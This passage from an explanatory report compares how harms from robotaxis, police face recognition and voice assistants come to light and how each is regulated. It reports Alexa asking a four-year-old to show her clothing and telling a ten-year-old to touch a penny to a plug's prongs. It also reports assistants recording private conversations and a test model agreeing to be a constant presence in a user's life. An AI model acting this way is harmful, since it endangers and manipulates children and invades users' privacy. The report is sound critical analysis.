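These two comparisons partly support the Pinellas sheriff's view that the problem is people. But without a face search, investigators in Fargo would not have heard of Lipps, and Jacksonville police would have had no reason to look for a car thief in Charlotte. These searches cover millions of people, so they can turn up a close lookalike from anywhere in the country, and the experiments on passport staff and line-ups indicate that reviewers will often accept one. Police forces and vendors who know this can't treat each mistaken match as one officer's surprising lapse. Both the software and its use contributed, but checking a suspect's whereabouts is the more dependable remedy, because it works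 whether the match is false or the photograph is stolen.

General warnings have not been enough. Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that described search results as "strictly investigative leads", but it didn't specify what evidence an officer needed before applying for a warrant. Detroit adopted a stricter rule in June 2024, in a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Officers there may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Three of the 15 arrests were in Detroit, all between 2019 and 2023, and none has occurred there since the settlement. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rule works. At the earlier rate of about three arrests in five years, the expected number in the 25 months to July 2026 would be 1.25, and there would still be a 29 percent chance of none. The evidence is weaker still because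 some arrests may not have been reported yet.

### What Alexa told two children

No comparable list exists for voice assistants, and the best-known cases are single exchanges that a parent happened to overhear. In early 2026 Christine Hosterman, a mother in Texas, reported that her four-year-old daughter had asked Alexa for a silly story and then started telling her own, about a princess. Alexa interrupted and said it would love to see what she was wearing. The girl said she had a skirt on, and Alexa asked to see it. When Hosterman challenged the device, it apologised and said it could not see. She unplugged it and removed every Alexa product from her home.

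Amazon said, in statements quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that Alexa+ misunderstood the child and tried to start a feature that describes what the camera sees. It said the camera never turned on because the device was using a child profile, which disables this feature. Amazon has since changed the software so that, when a child profile is in use, Alexa only replies that the feature is unavailable. A technology commentator, judging by how the exchange sounded, suspected that a human predator had taken over the conversation, but Amazon called it "functionally impossible" for an employee to do so. Amazon's account fits the words better, since an assistant that can comment on clothes would plausibly ask to see them. But only Amazon has the logs, and no outsider has confirmed its explanation.

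If Amazon is right, the child profile blocked the camera but did not stop Alexa from asking for a look. Hosterman objected that the device should not have said this to a child with or without a profile. This is fair, because the protection depended on a setting that parents have to choose. Laboratory tests have found the same weakness in other speech models, which can often recognise a child's voice but rarely adjust their answers to it. The incident was probably a near miss. It frightened a parent, but nothing suggests that the device took a picture.

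An incident in December 2021 came closer to physical injury. BBC News reported that a ten-year-old girl in the US was doing exercise challenges indoors when she asked Alexa for another one. It told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which could have caused a violent electric shock or a fire. Alexa had found the challenge on the web after it circulated on social media. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and shouted at the device to stop, and the girl said she was too clever to try it anyway. Amazon said it fixed the error as soon as it learned of it.

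Alexa apparently recognized the girl's request correctly and retrieved text that matched it, so better speech recognition would not have helped. Alexa had no check on whether the answer was safe.

### The Apple and Google settlements

Unwanted recordings have produced the largest legal claims against voice assistants. Apple settled first, agreeing in early 2025 to pay $95 million over five-year-old claims that Siri had listened in on private conversations. Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant going back to 2016 (Thubron, *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*). The plaintiffs alleged that false accepts had recorded their conversations and that Google had used the recordings to target advertising. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Google's settlement was still only a proposal when the deadline for claims arrived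 (Weaver, 2026, *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*).

A settlement shows that both sides preferred a certain payment to the risk of a trial. A company that cares only about money will settle for an amount *S* if

*S* < *p* × *D* + *C*

where *p* is its chance of losing, *D* the damages it would then owe and *C* the extra cost of going to trial. Suppose damages could reach $2 billion and a trial would cost $20 million (both numbers are invented). A payment of $68 million is then worthwhile if the chance of losing is above 2.4 percent. Google could have been almost sure of winning and still have paid, or it could have been worried. The sum doesn't reveal which.

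Experiments with television dialogue have repeatedly produced false accepts, so there is no doubt that they happen. The settlements did not establish how often they happened in people's homes, who listened to the recordings, or whether the recordings influenced advertising. A trial might have answered some of these questions in public. Claimants to Google's fund qualify by the devices they owned or their use of Google Assistant, so the number of claims won't answer these questions because it measures exposure rather than harm.

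### Why harm at home leaves few records

A harm becomes publicly known only if somebody notices it, connects it with the product and reports it to someone who keeps records. A robotaxi crash meets these conditions almost automatically. An arrested person notices the arrest but may not learn for years that face recognition was involved. The AI Incident Database lists Kimberlee Williams's arrest under its date in June 2021, although the case became public only in April 2026.

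Cases involving voice assistants often fail to meet even the first condition, and the company usually has the only detailed log. A single household's loss is also normally too small to interest a lawyer, so the recording claims reached court as class actions.

If users notice one harm in five, connect half of those with the assistant, and tell a journalist or regulator about one in a hundred of the harms they connect with it (all invented numbers), then one harm in a thousand becomes public (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001). Nobody knows the real fractions, and they surely vary. A strange remark to a four-year-old makes a good news story, so such incidents may be heavily over-represented among public cases.

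More serious harms may be harder to trace than near misses. Livdahl heard what Alexa told her daughter and could repeat it to reporters. If a child had touched the penny to the plug while alone, a hospital would probably have recorded an electric shock, and perhaps nobody would have asked where the idea came from.

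## What each industry must prove, and to whom

A law can require proof of safety before release, reports of harm afterwards, or compensation for people the product has injured. Lawmakers use all three for self-driving cars. For face recognition, they mostly regulate the police forces that use the software, not the companies that make it. For voice assistants, they rely largely on general privacy and consumer law.

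### A safety case for level crossings

The main way to argue that a self-driving car is safe enough is a safety case, a structured written argument backed by evidence. A real safety case contains many claims, but one claim with invented numbers is enough to show the method.

Suppose a company claims that its car will fail to recognise a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway, at most once in 100,000 approaches. It argues that the car would fail only if the map omitted the crossing and the cameras also missed it. Engineers audit the map and find that it omits one crossing in 1,000. They then test the software on 5,000 recorded approaches with the map switched off, and it misses the crossing in 50 of them, or one in 100. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 gives the claimed one in 100,000.

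A good reviewer will doubt that the company can simply multiply the two failure rates, because that is valid only if the failures are unrelated. A small, overgrown crossing on a farm road is both more likely to be missing from the map and harder to see. If the software misses one in ten of the crossings that the map omits, the true rate is one in 10,000, ten times what the company claimed. The company could test the software on crossings missing from the map, or keep its cars off farm roads and narrow its claim accordingly.

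UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole life of an autonomous product. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the maker must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent of the developers must assess the safety case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, but the maker must choose measurements that would reveal a false claim and keep taking them after release. In the example, the company would count the crossings that its cars failed to recognise on the road.

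ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. The Uber crash in Tempe fits the first description, because the engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. ISO 21448 requires engineers to make the hazardous situations they know about acceptably safe and to search for those they don't know about. They must also define how much risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that such a limit is necessary because a car in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves exactly as specified.

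### How safe is safe enough

Regulators usually define acceptable risk by comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds this comparison in the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles and in an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Only the EU rules tie the comparison to the conditions in which the car will operate.

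The EU rules also give an example rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which makers may replace with another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, well under half the American average of 1.10. By the same formula as for miles without a death, a fleet would need to run about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to support a claim that it meets this rate. No company can drive that far before release, so the evidence has to come mainly from simulation and argument.

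Waymo decides for itself whether a new software version is ready. Its best-documented criterion is the collision-avoidance test against a model of an attentive driver. Kusano and colleagues write that for each new set of operating conditions, the company also reviews how the conditions differ from earlier ones and which scenarios it has added. A 2025 paper by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describes about a dozen criteria, including cybersecurity and predicted collision risk. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company checks after release whether its cars still meet the measures it based its approval on.

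Waymo has published more than most of its competitors. But it mostly describes what it measures without giving the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how close a released version came to failing.

### US carmakers certify themselves

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets requirements for how automated driving software drives. A company that installs this software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore does not have to certify its driving.

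A company that removes the steering wheel may need an exemption from the standards. One way to get it is to show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new procedure, in use since June 2025, under which the agency can start with strict operating conditions and relax them as the software develops. NHTSA can therefore control in advance how a car without a steering wheel operates, but not how a Waymo with a steering wheel does, even though software drives both.

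Federal standards can regulate how a car behaves, and one will require automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration postponed the deadline for large carmakers from 2029 to 2031 because it doubted that all of them could certify their cars in time. A strict standard is useful only if the industry can meet it or the regulator is willing to keep non-compliant cars off the market.

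Once cars are on the road, NHTSA relies on crash reports and recalls. Before its 2021 reporting order, it learned haphazardly of crashes involving automated cars, often from the media. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. The order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report that its robotaxi passed a stopped school bus if it hit no one. A company must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that its cars have a safety defect, but it largely controls when it makes that determination.

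Rules for driving behaviour may follow. NHTSA asked for ideas in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was working on requirements. The federal agenda of planned rules mentions driving skills that NHTSA could assess with objective, repeatable tests. Like the Michigan competency test, these tests would not produce a crash rate. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017, and will accept comments until July 2027.

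California also requires its own permits. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and another state agency licenses companies to carry passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise, or restrict it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

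### Approval before use in Europe and Britain

Before selling a fully automated vehicle in the EU, its maker must convince a national approval authority, with documents, that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk. The EU requires the documents because it considers these systems too complex to assess through performance tests alone. Under a March amendment (European Union, 2026), the authority or a technical service working for it assesses the evidence.

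On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and generally recognise each other's approvals. The other suits countries such as the US, which would have to adopt it through their own rulemaking.

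Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN rules require a safety case, a company-wide system for managing safety, and monitoring after release. They set no single performance threshold, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Much therefore depends on how well each authority can judge a safety case. According to summaries of the negotiators' documents on the website GlobalAutoRegs, British officials pointed out in September that some requirements in the text have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan has also proposed discussing whether cars driven by a single large network need extra rules, because it is hard to find out afterwards why such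 a network made a decision.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, but nobody has yet turned it into a crash rate. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold certain safety information, which could deter managers from staying silent, as Cruise's did about the pedestrian its car dragged.

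The law firm Shoosmiths explains in its briefing *UN automated driving regulation* that most of the Act still awaits secondary legislation and guidance. Rules on software updates, however, have applied to new vehicle types since 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). Makers need a process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority has approved.

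### Face recognition: duties on police forces

No US federal law requires face recognition software to reach a minimum accuracy before police may use it. NIST's tests are voluntary, and NIST does not certify the software. A police force can buy software that did badly in the tests or that the developer never submitted.

State laws differ widely. In Illinois, private companies need consent before they collect face templates, and people can sue them, but the law doesn't cover the police. Washington State comes closest to requiring proof. A 2020 law requires public agencies to choose a vendor that lets independent testers check its software for accuracy and for differences in error rates between groups. The agency must also test the software in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. Since October 2024, Maryland has let police use a face match to support probable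 cause only together with other evidence they obtained independently.

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams is more specific about what counts as independent. Police there may not show a witness a photograph of someone they found through a face search unless they have other reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Under this rule, Jacksonville police would have needed something else connecting Jalil Richardson with the stolen car before holding the line-ups in his case. Detroit also had to audit its earlier cases back to 2017. The agreement binds only Detroit's police department, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

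The EU's AI Act will put duties on makers as well. It classes software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk, but not software that only verifies a claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock. Makers will have to assess risks, test accuracy and tell buyers what they found. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate. The exemption could remove the safeguard in cases where a mistake may lead to someone being detained.

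These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

British police have no specific law on face recognition. They rely on general policing powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. One reason was that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased by race or sex, which it had a duty to do even though the vendor kept details of the training data secret. The court did not find that the software was biased.

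The government promised a new law in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. Police technology would have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the planned watchdog could pause deployments, but the Home Office describes a weaker power. In extreme cases, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction.

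The announcement doesn't specify how large a gap between groups would fail the bias test. This matters because a gap can be statistically significant at one match threshold and not at another, as happened with Corsight's software. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner also asks whether the watchdog will have enough money and who will judge whether a particular use works. By 17 November the bill had not reached Parliament. In *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Big Brother Watch objects that the cameras have already spread to stations and shops.

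Shops are to get their own code of practice on facial recognition. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants it to be mandatory, according to the Biometric Update headline *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

### Voice assistants: mostly privacy and security

The US, the EU and Britain do not seem to require a company to prove to an authority that a voice assistant's answers are safe before it goes on sale. China comes closest, because companies there must pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Under a national standard, at least 90 percent of sampled answers should be acceptable. But the standard's list of risks mainly covers political and unlawful content, so passing is weak evidence that an assistant will give the right dose of a medicine.

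Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required makers of consumer products to analyse the risks before sale, including those from learning and predictive functions. Makers keep this analysis on file, and authorities can ask to see it. Makers must also report accidents in which a product causes death or serious harm to health. The regulation doesn't limit how many wrong answers a voice assistant may give. A new EU toy law also covers risks to children's mental health, but it doesn't apply until August 2030. Amazon's approval rules for AI toys take effect sooner, but they are a retailer's conditions, not law.

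Privacy law covers voice assistants' recordings better than it covers their advice. US companies generally need a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after federal authorities accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long and failing to honour parents' requests to delete data.

Child-protection rules for chatbots do not always cover smart speakers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. It exempts stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant unless they sustain a relationship with the user or are likely to elicit emotional responses. A speaker that agreed to be a constant presence in a user's life, as the model tested by Kim and colleagues often did, might lose the exemption.

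Product-security law protects the owner from hackers. Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected devices since April 2024, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require extra checks on home assistants from December 2027. A speaker could meet all these requirements and still tell a child to touch a penny to a plug. In the US, a maker must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may be substantially hazardous, but it is unclear whether bad advice from a speaker would count as a defect.

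### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A maker can be liable for a defect that a later update introduced.

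The directive helps a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi more than someone wrongly arrested. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of liberty or privacy as such. A European in Angela Lipps's position could not use it to claim for 163 days in jail, although she might be able to claim for a resulting psychiatric illness. Someone who followed bad advice from a smart speaker would still have to show what the advice was, so the case may depend on whether the company kept the recording.

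### The three applications side by side

The table gives the main duties in December 2026.

| Application | Who must show what | Before or after release | Threshold | Reports owed | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | US: the maker certifies equipment; California also requires permits. EU: the maker presents safety evidence to an authority | Before, but US federal standards don't cover automated driving | EU: no unreasonable risk, judged against human drivers. US: none for driving | US: serious crashes within five days, defects within five working days | The company, NHTSA through recalls, California's DMV, EU authorities |
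| Police face recognition | Britain: the force shows that its use is lawful and that it has checked for bias. US: depends on the state or city | Before and during use; EU duties on makers start in December 2027 | British guidance for live cameras: under one false alert per 1,000 faces. Usually none for photograph searches | No general duty to report false matches | The police force, courts, Britain's data protection regulator |
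| Voice assistants | EU: the maker analyses risks and keeps the file. US: no proof about answers | EU: before sale, but without approval | None for wrong answers | EU: serious accidents. US: substantial hazards within 24 hours | The company, consumer safety and privacy authorities, courts |

### One faulty update in three systems

Suppose an update raises each system's failure rate in one situation from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

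For a robotaxi, the situation might be a cyclist passing on the inside while the car turns. If the fleet meets 5,000 such cyclists a week, the update raises failures from one every two weeks to five a week. Without the update, five or more failures in a week would happen by chance about once in 6,000 weeks. A company that counts these failures would notice within a week or so, and could restore the old version within days.

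If NHTSA relied on crash reports alone, it would learn of the problem much later. If one failure in 500 leads to a reportable crash, the first report would arrive after nearly two years on average, and it would look like an isolated accident. Complaints from cyclists could alert California's DMV sooner, and it could then suspend the permit. An approval authority would hear of the update beforehand only if the maker thought it relevant, and a maker could easily overlook a side effect, as Waymo did with its school-bus fault.

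For face recognition, suppose that an update raises the rate at which searches with blurred images return a stranger from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A police force that runs 5,000 such searches a year would get five false matches a year instead of one every two years. Nobody would see a pattern, because each match would go to a different detective and look plausible. Rerunning 10,000 test searches after the update would reveal the problem immediately, with about ten false matches instead of one, provided that the test included blurred images. Without such a test, the first sign might be an arrested person's alibi, and the public might not hear of the arrest for months.

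Police learn of mistakes faster with live cameras than with photograph searches, because officers speak to the person on the spot. Essex Police stopped its deployments after three false alerts in nine days. A chief of police could also stop photograph searches at once, but would first have to know about the problem. Britain's data protection regulator can order a force to stop processing the data, normally after an investigation. The proposed watchdog doesn't exist yet.

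After an update, a voice assistant might mishear the dose in one medicine reminder in 1,000. With 100,000 reminders a week, wrong ones would rise from 10 to 100. If one wrong reminder in 1,000 became public, as in the earlier illustration, the first news story would appear after about ten weeks, by which time roughly 1,000 people would have received a wrong reminder. The company's logs would record these reminders as completed requests. The company could find the fault sooner by checking a sample of recordings, with users' consent, and then reverse the update on its servers within hours. No authority routinely receives data that would reveal the fault.

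### Proof before release or monitoring after it

Supporters of requiring approval before release point out that many of the people at risk never chose the product. They argue that someone other than the maker should be able to block a release, because the maker holds most of the evidence and earns money only after the product is out. Refusing permission is also easier than withdrawing a service that people already use half a million times a week.

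Opponents can reply that no authority can verify a very low risk in advance. If testing a death rate takes 750 million miles of driving, the authority must rely mostly on documents, which can mislead. Boeing's regulators, for example, accepted a misleading argument about the 737 MAX. Delay can also cause injuries. At its March 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet drives about 208 million miles a year. If its published comparison with human drivers is right and every mile replaces human driving, delaying that driving by a year would mean about 650 more injury crashes, or about 190 under the harshest benchmark calculated earlier.

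But these figures come from miles that Waymo drove after release. Cruise could have made the same promise before its cars had a driving record, and they later crashed more often than Uber drivers. A regulator can limit the harm from a wrong decision by approving a small fleet first and expanding the permit as evidence accumulates. California's permits and NHTSA's new exemptions both allow this.

One argument for releasing first and monitoring afterwards is that only a large fleet will meet rare hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Another is that requiring fresh approval for every new version would delay all updates, including repairs. Waymo's school-bus correction, for example, reached all its cars in 12 days. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities examine how a company develops and changes its AI instead of re-approving every updated model.

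The main objection to monitoring is that it works only after somebody has been harmed. Near misses could give an earlier warning. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, ranking by distance to the vehicle ahead placed a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. But the recordings were of human drivers, and robotaxis may get into dangerous situations differently. Monitoring also depends on honest reports, which regulators did not get from Cruise.

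Both arguments for early release are weaker for face recognition than for cars. Laboratory tests are quick to repeat, so testing each update before release would cause little delay. Monitoring after release is also a poorer substitute for testing, because false matches in photograph searches are so hard to notice.
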